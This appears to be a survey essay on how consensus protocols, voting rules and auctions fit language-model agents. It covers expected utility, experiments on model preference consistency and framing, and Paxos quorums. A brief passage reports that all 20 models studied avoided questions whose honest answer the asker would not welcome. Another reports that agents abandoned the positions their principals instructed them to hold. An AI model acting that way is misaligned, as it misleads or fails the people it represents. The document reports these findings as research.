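# Consensus protocols, voting rules and auctions when the participants reason in natural language

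## Coordination mechanisms, preferences and language-model agents

A coordination mechanism is a rule by which several participants, each with its own information and often its own aims, reach one outcome. Three long-established families are consensus protocols, voting rules and auctions. Computers use consensus protocols to keep copies of the same data identical, committees and electorates use voting rules, and sellers use auctions to find a buyer and a price. Participants now also include programs that run on large language models, take instructions in ordinary prose and use it to talk to one another. Some researchers hold that the classical mechanisms do not suit these programs because the mechanisms assume preferences that are fixed, numerical and aligned. To assess that claim, we first need to know what each family assumes.

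### What a mechanism is

The technical sense of "mechanism" goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. Describing a mechanism therefore means specifying the participants, the possible outcomes, the messages each participant may send, and the rule. The outcome may include payments. A message that a participant sends to the mechanism is called a report, whether or not it is true.

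Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, expresses the same idea in symbols. Each participant i has a type θᵢ, which is all the private information that bears on its preferences or beliefs, and a set Mᵢ of messages it can send. A function g takes one message from each participant and returns an outcome. The definition doesn't require messages to be numbers, so Mᵢ may be a set of prices, a set of rankings or the set of all English sentences under a hundred words. However, the choice of Mᵢ affects how much anyone can prove about g.

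A guarantee is a result of that kind: a proof that the outcome will have some desirable property, provided that the participants satisfy stated assumptions. Economists prize one guarantee in particular, strategy-proofness, which means that no participant can gain by a false report, whatever the others do. Suppose that participants report their types directly and that F is the rule. Then F is strategy-proof if, for every participant,

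u(F(θ, r), θ) ≥ u(F(θ′, r), θ)

for every true type θ, every false type θ′ and every set of reports r from the others. The left side is what the participant gets from honesty and the right side what it gets from lying, both measured by its true preferences.

The Nobel committee's example of a piano sale shows how much the outcome depends on the assumptions. Erika owns a piano worth x to her and y to Peter, and neither knows the other's value. They name prices simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both were honest, they would trade exactly when Peter valued the piano more. But Erika does better by asking for a little more than x, and Peter by offering a little less than y. If their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each names a price that is a linear function of the true value, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when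 y exceeds x by at least a quarter. If x is 0.4 and y is 0.6, they don't trade, even though a sale would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation realises all the gains from trade in this situation.

A mechanism can still produce a good outcome when one of its assumptions is false. Erika and Peter, for example, still trade when their values lie far apart. A false assumption removes the guarantee, but the outcome is unknown unless someone has proved the assumption necessary or has run the experiment. Showing that agents violate a mechanism's assumptions is therefore not enough to show that the mechanism fails for them.

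### Three families and the problems behind them

Engineers devised consensus protocols to build reliable machines from parts that break. The usual remedy for an unreliable processor is to run several and take the majority of their outputs, which works only if the healthy processors all start from the same input. A faulty sensor can prevent this by sending different readings to different processors. All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017) traces the problem to a 1978 paper on SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control. Leslie Lamport, in a note on Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), credits people who were working on SIFT before he arrived. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recast it as a story of generals, some of whom may be traitors, camped around a city and communicating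 only by messenger. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With unsigned messages, this is possible if and only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, so withstanding one traitor takes at least four generals. Unforgeable signatures remove the two-thirds requirement.

Voting rules address an older problem, which is how a group whose members disagree can make one choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* credits two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Condorcet and Borda, with founding the subject. Condorcet found the problem that has occupied the field since. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so comparing the options in pairs produces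 a cycle. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that he asked which procedures could combine complete rankings of a fixed list of options, one from each member of a fixed group, into a single ranking for the group. With three or more options, no procedure meets all of a short list of conditions that each seem reasonable.

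The seller in an auction may want the item to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know their valuations (a valuation is the most money a participant would pay for an outcome), and they have reason to conceal them. When the highest sealed bid wins and the winner pays it, bidders "shade" their bids by offering less than the item is worth to them, as Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* explains. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, calculated how much they should shade in a simple case. If N bidders draw their valuations evenly from the range 0 to 1, each should bid (N − 1)/N of its valuation, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. Vickrey proposed letting the highest bidder win but pay only the second-highest bid. With valuations of 100, 80 and 60 and honest bids, the first bidder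 wins and pays 80, and would still pay 80 after shading the bid to 95. Under this rule, bidding one's exact valuation is the best policy whatever the others' values, as a set of university lecture notes, *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, proves in a few lines.

### Participants that work in language

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, decides and acts, often for someone else. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, in the legal sense of the word. (Economists often use "principal" for whoever designs the mechanism, as Novikov does.) The principal's written instructions are the agent's brief. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares these programs with the software agents of earlier decades and calls the equivalent component a profile, which can range from a one-line role to an elaborate persona.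 Programmers wrote out the older agents' beliefs, goals and plans explicitly, whereas a language-model agent has to interpret a text, using a model whose training is hard to inspect.

The brief is only the beginning of an agent's context, the text that the model takes in before each decision. The context serves as the agent's short-term memory and grows as messages arrive. Bădică and colleagues contrast this with an old-fashioned expert system, which revises a stored record when it is given a new fact. Telling a language model that Google has a new chief executive does not change the model itself; the statement stays in the context and affects the answers for the rest of that session. An agent's preferences in a particular negotiation likewise come from the model's training and from its context, and the other participants, including those whose principals want something else, write part of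 that context.

A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the program around it typically draws one at random, so the same prompt may produce a different response on another run. An agent might therefore rank an option first on one run and second on the next, whereas a bidder in Vickrey's theory has the same valuation however often the auction is run.

When a language-model agent acts for a principal, the principal writes a brief, the agent interprets it in light of the conversation so far, and the agent sends a report to the mechanism. Strategy-proofness applies only to the last step. It removes the incentive to misreport a preference that the participant already has, but it does not help when the agent has misread the brief.

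### The claim that classical mechanisms do not fit

In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism in which agents also tell their neighbours how their decisions would change if conditions did. They argue that consensus protocols, voting rules and auctions "assume static preferences and shared objectives" and cannot capture reasoning that is dynamic, textual and only partially aligned. They later criticise distributed optimisation, in which computers exchange gradients (numbers that show how an objective changes with each variable), for assuming "numerical signals". The word "textual" implies the same criticism of the three classical mechanisms. The claim therefore has three parts, namely that classical mechanisms assume fixed preferences, numeric signals and shared objectives. Bădică and colleagues warn that much recent work on language-model agents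 borrows the vocabulary of older research without its principles, so the three parts are worth examining separately.

"Fixed" is the vaguest of the three words, because it can mean that preferences never change or only that they stay the same while the mechanism runs. No family of mechanisms requires the first, since a committee can vote again next month, but voting rules and ordinary auctions do require the second. A voting rule turns one set of rankings into one result, and Vickrey's bidder knows its valuation when it bids. Even here, the theory is less rigid than the charge suggests. Arrow required a procedure to work for every set of rankings people might have, because he wanted to choose the procedure before anyone knew them, and Novikov's survey covers a whole branch of mechanism design for participants whose types change over time. Consensus protocols don't require preferences, and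 their proofs are the same whether the message is a general's opinion on whether to attack or a radar reading.

The criticism that these mechanisms rely on numbers applies to auctions, where a bid is a sum of money. In working out how bidders bid below their true values, Vickrey also assumed that utility is linear in money, so that a gain of 20 is worth twice a gain of 10. The criticism does not apply to Arrow's voters, whose rankings are ordinal and don't show how strongly they prefer one option to another, though later theorists have also studied rules that use grades or utilities. It does not apply to consensus either, because the values can be words such as "attack" and "retreat". Lamport and colleagues mention two natural ways for a general to combine the values received: the median, which requires values that can be ordered, and the majority, which only requires checking whether two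 values are the same.

The least plausible part of Chopra and colleagues' criticism is that these mechanisms assume shared objectives. They cite Arrow's book for voting rules, but one of Arrow's conditions is that the procedure must handle any combination of individual rankings, however opposed. Vickrey starts with buyers and sellers who profit by misreporting. Condorcet's jury theorem does assume a common goal, but it covers the special case in which the votes have a correct answer to find. It shows that if jurors judge independently and are all equally likely to be right, better than chance but short of certain, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. The criticism is closest to being right about consensus protocols, which Chopra and colleagues' introduction associates with "shared global objectives". In the Byzantine generals problem, the loyal generals all carry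 out the same algorithm, and the theory does not explain why they should. But they need not want the same order to win, and the traitors can have any goals as long as they make up less than a third of the generals.

| Family | Fixed preferences? | Numeric signals? | Shared objectives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocols | No. They need an input value from each participant, and no preference over values | No. Any value will do if participants can tell whether two are the same | In part. Loyal participants all follow the protocol, but need not favour the same value |
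| Voting rules | Yes, for the length of one vote | Mostly no. Rankings are enough for most rules; some take scores | No, apart from special cases such as the jury theorem |
| Auctions | Yes, in the standard case: each bidder knows its valuation when it bids | Yes. Bids are sums of money | No. Bidders and seller have opposed interests |

No family makes all three assumptions. Auctions make two of them, and are the family that can least be accused of presupposing harmony. The claim is therefore partly wrong as a description of the classical mechanisms, but it could still be right that language-model agents are hard to fit to any of them. Some voting rules need only a ranking of the options, but an agent's instructions in plain English may not determine one.

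### Three departments and one supplier

Suppose that a company has to buy one piece of software from one of three suppliers, X, Y and Z. Supplier X is the cheapest and also the youngest firm. Supplier Y is the dearest, has a long record of looking after sensitive data, and needs four months to install its product. Supplier Z falls between them on price and can start in two weeks, but stores its customers' data with a subcontractor. Three departments have a say, and each sends a language-model agent with a brief of one sentence:

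- Finance: "Keep the three-year cost down, but avoid a firm that might not last three years."
- Security: "Customer data must stay safe, and we would rather not move it twice."
- Sales: "Get us something the team can use before the trade fair in ten weeks."

A consensus protocol would need a supplier's name as input and would ensure that all three agents recorded the same one. A voting rule would need each agent's ranking of X, Y and Z. An auction would need amounts of money from each agent, perhaps what its department would pay from its own budget to have one supplier instead of another. The briefs do not provide any of these inputs directly. Finance has two aims that conflict in the case of X, and does not state how much risk a given saving is worth. Sales has a reason to rank Z above Y, whose installation would miss the fair, but does not mention price or data.

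The agents may also talk before they report. If the security agent writes that Z's subcontractor lost customer records last year, that sentence enters the other two agents' contexts. The sales agent, whose brief doesn't mention data, may or may not drop Z, and its choice may change on a second run with the same three briefs.

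## Fixed and numeric preferences, and whether language models have them

Suppose the sales agent picks supplier Z in the morning and supplier X in the afternoon, with the same one-sentence brief both times. It may have read something new in between, or someone may have listed the suppliers in a different order. Or it may never have had a definite ranking of the two. Someone who says that language-model agents lack fixed, numeric preferences could mean any of these things, and they don't all cause problems for the same mechanisms.

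This section distinguishes four properties of preferences. Preferences are stable over time if the participant would choose the same way later, provided nothing relevant had changed. They are invariant to description if the choice does not depend on how the options are worded or ordered. They are consistent if they are complete (of any two options, the participant prefers one or is indifferent between them) and transitive (a participant who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). They are numeric if they assign numbers to the options that contain more information than a ranking. A voter who always ticks the first name on the ballot has preferences that are stable between elections but not invariant to description. A voter with a firm and consistent ranking may still have no numbers to go with it.

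Two further kinds of stability need to be distinguished when the participant is a program that picks its words partly at random. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) separates reliability across repeated runs from persistence within a single interaction, because an average can be stable even when individual preferences don't persist. If a hundred copies of the sales agent each spend an hour in discussion, sixty may favour Z at the start and sixty at the end, even though as many as eighty switched along the way.

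### From rankings to sums of money

The weakest numeric form is an ordinal preference, which is only a ranking. If the security agent ranks Y above X and X above Z, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for Y, X and Z represent its preferences, and so do scores of 1,000, 2 and 1.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to learn more by asking about lotteries, in which chance decides among several outcomes. Their theorem rests on four axioms. Preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive. They must be continuous: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. They must also satisfy independence, which means that someone who prefers L to M still prefers a 30% chance of L to a 30% chance of M when the remaining 70% brings the same thing in both cases. A participant who satisfies all four chooses as if to maximise expected utility,

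U(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the lottery L yields outcome xₖ with probability pₖ.

We can find the security agent's utilities by setting Y at 1 and Z at 0 and asking what chance of Y, with Z otherwise, the agent would consider as good as X for certain. If the answer is 70%, X has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary. Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that any two such utility functions for the same preferences differ by a positive affine transformation, v = au + b with a > 0. For example, multiplying by 100 and adding 50 gives 150 for Y, 120 for X and 50 for Z, and the difference between Z and X is still seven thirds of the difference between X and Y. Squaring the original utilities is not allowed, because it gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the ranking but wrongly implies that the agent would prefer a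 60% chance of Y, with Z otherwise, to X for certain.

Each participant's scale has its own a and b, so adding the security agent's 0.7 to a figure from the sales agent is meaningless. Valuing outcomes in money gives participants a common unit, but it also requires each of them to be able to compare every outcome with a sum of money.

### What a cycle costs

An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Suppose the sales agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and holds a reservation with X. A broker offers to change the reservation to Z for £100. The agent prefers Z, so it pays. The broker then offers to change Z to Y for another £100, and Y to X for £100 more. The agent accepts both offers and ends up with its original reservation, having paid £300, and the broker can repeat the cycle. Economists call this a money pump. Buchanan and Foster give it as a reason to test models,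 because a counterparty could use it to take wealth from the agent's principal.

The money pump works only if each preference is worth more than £100 to the agent, the broker knows the cycle, and the agent judges each offer by itself. An agent that foresaw all three offers could refuse the first.

Cycles also differ in how much they cost. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who buys one basket of goods for 11 when a second would have cost 8. At other prices, the same shopper buys the second basket for 9 when the first would have cost 7. Each time, the shopper pays extra for the basket they turned down the other time. A trader who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to the shopper at its higher price would make 4 + 1 = 5, a quarter of the 20 that the shopper spent.

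### A change of mind as new information

A participant can change its mind and still have fixed preferences. In papers from 1967 and 1968 on games whose players know different things, John Harsanyi introduced types, which let a modeller keep a participant's utility function fixed and attribute every change of mind to a change in beliefs.

The security agent might not know whether Z's subcontractor is careful or careless. Z is worth 10 to the agent if the subcontractor is careful and 0 if it is careless, while Y is worth 6 either way. The agent initially puts the probability of carelessness at 20%, so Z's expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8, more than Y's 6. It then learns that the subcontractor lost customer records last year, which it considers six times as likely for a careless firm as for a careful one. Bayes' rule moves the odds of carelessness from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. Z's expected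 value falls to 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent now prefers Y, although its utility function hasn't changed.

If a mechanism collects reports after discussion ends, an agent's preferences often need to be stable only when it reports. The agent's type is what it knows at that moment, and a strategy-proof rule still gives it no reason to misreport.

The defence requires the modeller to write down in advance every state of the world that could matter, the agent's utility for each option in each state, a starting probability for each state, and the probability of each possible message in each state. When the participants converse in English, the possible messages include anything someone might write.

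Now suppose another agent points out that Z's standard contract lets Z use its customers' sales notes to train products that it sells to their competitors. The modeller's listed states covered only whether a subcontractor was careful or careless, not this clause. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among the listed states and cannot add a new one, so the model predicts no change, but the security agent understands the message and drops Z.

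The modeller can always add the missing state afterwards and choose utilities that make the switch rational, but could have done the same just as easily if the agent had kept Z. Including a state called "something we have not thought of" from the start is more honest but hardly more useful, since the modeller would still have to say what Z is worth in that state without knowing what the state is. A fixed utility function can therefore still describe the persuaded agent, but it no longer predicts what the agent will do.

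### Tastes that last and tastes made on the spot

George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed a strong form of the fixed-preference assumption in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They wanted economists to treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, and to explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes and accumulated skill. On this account, someone listens to more music every year because past listening has trained their ear and they get more from each hour, not because their taste has changed. Stigler and Becker defended the proposal as a rule of method, arguing that a change of taste can explain any behaviour and so explains very little.

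Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had already published experiments that are hard to fit into this rule. In 1971 they offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the long shot, though the bets were the same and they had learned nothing new. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people naming a price start from the size of the prize and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning. On this view, people often have no settled valuation before they are asked, and the method of asking helps to construct one. David Grether and Charles Plott, economists who suspected an artefact, repeated the experiment in 1979 with tighter controls and found the same reversals.

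Stigler and Becker's rule works best when circumstances have changed and one can look for the change. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept the circumstances the same and changed only the question. Choosing a mechanism is closer to this second case, because participants state which option they prefer under a voting rule and how much they would pay in an auction. A department could rank Z above Y on a ballot and still bid more for Y.

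### The principal, the brief and the default

With a delegated choice there is also the matter of whose preference is under discussion. The finance department has preferences of its own, perhaps only half formed. Its brief expresses some of them in a sentence. The model has a default, meaning the way it tends to choose when its instructions leave the matter open. (In this literature a model's preference is usually just a disposition to choose one thing over another, with no implication that the model feels anything.)

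When a principal's instructions leave a preference unstated, a language model falls back on its own default. Buchanan and Foster measured default attitudes to risk by asking twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. They fitted the choices to the formula V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is the square of that return plus the square of the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β varied almost fourfold, from about 0.003 to 0.011. A portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% has an R of 136, while one with a return of 11% and a standard deviation of 30% has an R of 1,021. The safer portfolio therefore has the higher V whenever β exceeds 5/885, or about 0.0056. The fitted value is 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini, so a principal who wrote only "invest this sensibly"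 could get the safer portfolio from GPT-4o and the riskier one from GPT-4o mini, even though the same company makes both.

Most experiments measure a language model's default preferences, because these can be studied without a principal for the model to represent. When a model chooses on a principal's behalf, the results apply only to the extent that the principal's instructions leave gaps.

### Whether the choices form an order

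Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the fullest case that models have consistent preferences by default. They described 500 possible events in short sentences, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them, in both orders and repeatedly. To allow for noise, they treated the utility of each event as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², which makes the probability of choosing x over y

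P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A good fit means that one set of utilities accounts for most of the choices.

The fit improved steadily with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected if every pair were settled by a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. These results are evidence against the view that language models produce opinions at random.

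Still, the models' answers had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) removed this weakness by having 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose between a shorter and a longer batch of work, between two questions to answer, or between two professional assignments. Again, the more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. The models' default preferences also favored particular things, some of which are awkward in a model acting on someone's behalf. All 20 models steered away from questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome.

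A model that prefers one outcome to another need not be motivated by it, as a bidder is by a prize. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between preference and motivation in experiments where an outcome the model had ranked highly depended on its success in a separate writing task. Mechanisms that steer participants with rewards rely on preferences to motivate them, so a well-fitted utility function is not enough to show that a payment would influence a model.

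*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) disputes that language models' preferences are consistent. The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, keeping 100 of these "ladders" after checks. Models then chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should choose the ladder's statement at least as often with each step up. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model met this standard on 25.3% of its choice-frequency curves, the middle one on 54.1% and the largest on 41.3%. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, though larger models were still not reliably more consistent.

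The standard is strict, because a single dip at any of the ladder's six steps, even from 50% to 48%, counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 95% of the time would pass on only about 74% of its curves, which is roughly the best score in the experiment. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible. Three events drawn at random from 500 are mostly far apart in value, while neighbouring rungs of a ladder are close together, and a chooser that is reliable about large differences can still be erratic about small ones.

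Buchanan and Foster's experiment gives similar evidence. They showed twelve models pairs of portfolios and required a one-letter answer, with no reasoning beforehand. All twelve always chose a portfolio that had both a higher return and lower risk. On transitivity, eleven scored at least 0.957 out of 1, including four that scored 1, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Preference cycles do occur in these models, but a broker who wanted to exploit one would have to search for it.

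A model can rank options consistently and still choose badly for a stated purpose. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. One small model, Qwen3-4B, kept the same preference when the order of the offers was swapped. But when the prompts set a deadline of between one and five years, it chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, about half the time, depending largely on the order of the offers. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones chose sensibly in 95% to 100% of cases. Qwen3-4B had a stable default but did not adjust it to the stated purpose, which is what a delegate most needs to be able to do.

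### Position, extra options and wording

Models do worst on invariance to description. Buchanan and Foster showed each model two identical portfolios labelled A and B. A model unaffected by the labels would split its answers equally and score 1. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning they nearly always chose the same letter.

Choosing by position does no harm when the options are identical. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as the way a model expresses indifference when it cannot answer "either", because fitted utilities predict choices better when one averages over both orders and so counts "always A" as a tie. Buchanan and Foster's data largely support this interpretation. They tested seven models with public weights, and position never decided the choice in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It decided 14% of the choices that traded return against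 risk, and 42% of those in which the two portfolios had equal fitted utility. The 14% is harder to explain as indifference, since the model's own fitted preference did favour one portfolio in those choices. Asking for each comparison in both orders is an easy precaution. Asking for reasons is not dependable, since the measured position bias grew in four small models that had to reason before answering.

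Adding a third option can change how strongly a model prefers one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio worse than both of the originals, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. (This "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.) Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 means the odds did not change. On a single comparison, the lowest score corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and the highest to a change of about 17%. The models mostly kept their ranking of the two originals, but the strength of the preference changed. This matters little for a mechanism that uses only rankings, but one that uses preference strengths will receive numbers that depend partly on which other options were listed.

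Rewording has similar effects. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions inside long software logs, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated. But even when utilities are highly correlated over hundreds of outcomes, outcomes with similar utilities can switch order. When Buchanan and Foster put their portfolio question in a more compact layout, the fitted β of one model, Ministral 3, fell from 0.011 to 0.004. The fitted values imply that its chance of choosing the safer of the two portfolios described earlier fell from 62% to 47%.

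*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest effect of wording. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models a life-or-death vote, 20 times in each of two versions. In the first version, whoever chooses A survives, and whoever chooses B dies if fewer than half of all people choose B. The second version starts with the group's choice. If most people choose A, those who chose B die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's moved only from 25% to 35%.

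Wang and Zhang call the versions logically equivalent, which is nearly true, but the second doesn't state that people who choose A will survive, and it omits the case of an exact tie. A careful reader would infer the missing fact, so its omission probably doesn't explain all of a swing of more than 64 percentage points, though it may explain some of it. Their label "pro-social" for option B is also questionable, because everyone would survive if everyone chose A. The experiment does show that a prompt's emphasis can determine which option a model chooses by default when it answers in one word. Harsanyi's defence helps little here unless the emphasis itself counts as information, such as a hint about what the writer wants to hear. A language model may well treat it that way, since its instructions also arrive as text, but in that case the wording of a ballot also sends voters a message.

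### How much of the brief gets through

A written persona can change what a model prefers as well as how it talks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in the internal activity of two models that predicts their choices between tasks. Readings along this direction can change sign when the model takes on an evil persona, so the model's default preferences do not stay fixed underneath the persona. How precisely a written persona can set a preference is a separate question.

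Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured both the default and the effect of a brief. Three models played three games for up to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In a public goods game, contributions cost the giver but enrich the pair. In a collective-risk game, too small a joint contribution may bring a loss on both players, and in the third game the players draw on a shared stock that can run out. Moves also had stated effects on the environment. From the models' moves, Abels and colleagues estimated the weights in a utility function which, apart from its scale, is

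U = m[(1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money] − q × (gap between the two) + e × environment.

The weights were fitted together with allowances for short-sighted planning, habit and random slips, so that errors would not be mistaken for preferences. The same models also took 15 choice tests that target the same weights. Ten of these are established tests from research on people.

With no persona, the models showed different preferences in the tests and the games. In the tests, all three models valued the partner's money about as highly as their own. In the games, they gave the partner's money a weight close to zero and showed less concern for the environment. They also took more money than their test weights predicted, even in final rounds, where poor planning for later rounds cannot be the reason. Weights from one game predicted choices in another fairly well. The models therefore seem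 to have something like a stable disposition in play, which the standard questions do not reliably measure. This resembles the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people, whose preferences changed with how they were elicited.

Abels and colleagues then tested instructed preferences by writing 24 personas in ordinary prose, 23 of which had specific target weights. Estimated weights in the games followed the targets closely overall, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. Agents followed extreme instructions well. Personas told to ignore the partner's money placed an average weight of 0.05 on it, and those told to care only about the partner's money placed 0.93 on it. Intermediate targets produced less distinct results, with targets of one third and one half for the weight on money yielding estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. An instruction to care only about the environment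 yielded a weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the game with the shared stock. Each persona had only one wording, so the effect of rephrasing it is unknown. These results suggest that prose instructions can convey what should matter to an agent, but are a poor way to specify how much of one thing it should give up for another.

Discussion can lead agents to abandon positions they were clearly instructed to hold. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave agents committed positions on a disputed policy. Without discussion, all the agents in the five models tested kept to their side for 20 rounds. When they could discuss the issue, agents running on GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps, those on Claude Sonnet 5 stayed partly separate, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their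 camps. Yielding to a good argument is consistent with a fixed utility function, but a principal who sent an agent as a committed advocate may still object.

Training can set a preference more exactly than written instructions can. Buchanan and Foster trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, towards two chosen levels of risk aversion. For a target β of 0.0045 they measured 0.00456, on portfolios not used in training, and for a target of 0.0001 they measured 0.000087. Training also nearly eliminated the model's position bias between identical options. But the principal must already have a number to train towards, and the finance department may never have worked out how much risk a given saving is worth.

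## Consensus protocols: participants who do not care which value wins

A consensus protocol's result does not have to reflect the finance department's view of how much risk a saving is worth. It can be any of the three suppliers, but all the agents must record the same one, even if a computer breaks down halfway through.

### Agreement, validity and termination

Computer scientists usually define the problem by three requirements. Agreement means that no two working participants decide on different values. Validity means that somebody proposed the value they decide on. Termination means that every working participant eventually decides, although Lamport's *Fast Paxos* requires this only when enough participants are working and can communicate.

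Each requirement rules out a trivial way of meeting the others. In *The Part-Time Parliament*, Lamport (1998) imagined legislators on a Greek island who each keep a ledger of numbered decrees, and no two ledgers may contradict each other. The legislators could meet this requirement by leaving every ledger blank, so they also need termination. Without validity, they could all write down the same stock decree regardless of what anyone proposed.

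Agreement and validity are safety properties, which ensure that the group never decides wrongly. Termination is a liveness property, which ensures that the group eventually decides.

Protocols also differ in the faults they withstand. A participant with a crash fault stops, and may restart later, but never sends a false message. A Byzantine participant may do anything, including sending different false messages to different participants. It need not be malicious, and *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) considers software errors as well as attacks. Surviving f crashes takes 2f + 1 participants, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) explains. Surviving f Byzantine faults takes 3f + 1, the same minimum as in Lamport's generals problem with unsigned messages. The three departments' agents could therefore tolerate one crash but not one Byzantine fault.

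### Why two quorums share an honest member

The figure of 3f + 1 comes from counting. A quorum is the number of matching messages that a protocol requires before it commits to a value. Suppose there are N participants, of whom up to f are Byzantine. Those f may stay silent, so a protocol that waited for more than N − f replies might wait for ever. A quorum can therefore have at most N − f members. Two quorums of that size have 2(N − f) places to fill from only N participants, so the number of members they share is at least

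2(N − f) − N = N − 2f.

The shared members could include all f Byzantine participants, so the overlap must contain at least f + 1 members to guarantee an honest one. This requires N − 2f ≥ f + 1, or N ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 participants, each quorum has 2f + 1 members and any two quorums share at least f + 1. For example, with four participants, quorums of three share at least two members, at most one of whom is Byzantine.

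Two quorums cannot confirm different values for the same decision if they share at least one honest member, because that member would have had to confirm both values, which the protocol forbids. Where participants can fail only by crashing, any shared member is enough, and two majorities always share at least one.

Lamport's generals could avoid the two-thirds requirement by signing their messages, but this relied on their being able to detect a missing message. If messages can take arbitrarily long, nobody can tell a silent participant from a slow one, and the requirement applies even with signatures.

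### Paxos, Raft and the contents of the message

Paxos tolerates participants that crash but not ones that lie. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) describes the protocol in two phases. In the first, a proposer picks a proposal number and asks a majority of participants to promise to ignore any proposal with a lower number. Each replies with that promise and the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any. In the second phase, the proposer sends out a value for acceptance. If any reply included an earlier proposal, the proposer must use the value from the highest-numbered one. Otherwise, it may use any value. The group has chosen a value once a majority has accepted a proposal containing it.

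Suppose the finance agent sends proposal 1, for supplier Z, and the finance and security agents accept it. Two out of three is a majority, so the group has chosen Z. The sales agent has heard none of this and wants X. It starts proposal 2 and asks the security agent and itself for promises. The security agent replies that it accepted Z under number 1, so the sales agent has to propose Z. Asking the finance agent instead would have led to the same result, because every majority contains at least one of the two agents that accepted Z.

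The numbers in this exchange only order the attempts. A participant decides whether to accept a proposal by comparing its number with the promises it has made, and never looks at the value, which can be a supplier's name or a ten-page contract.

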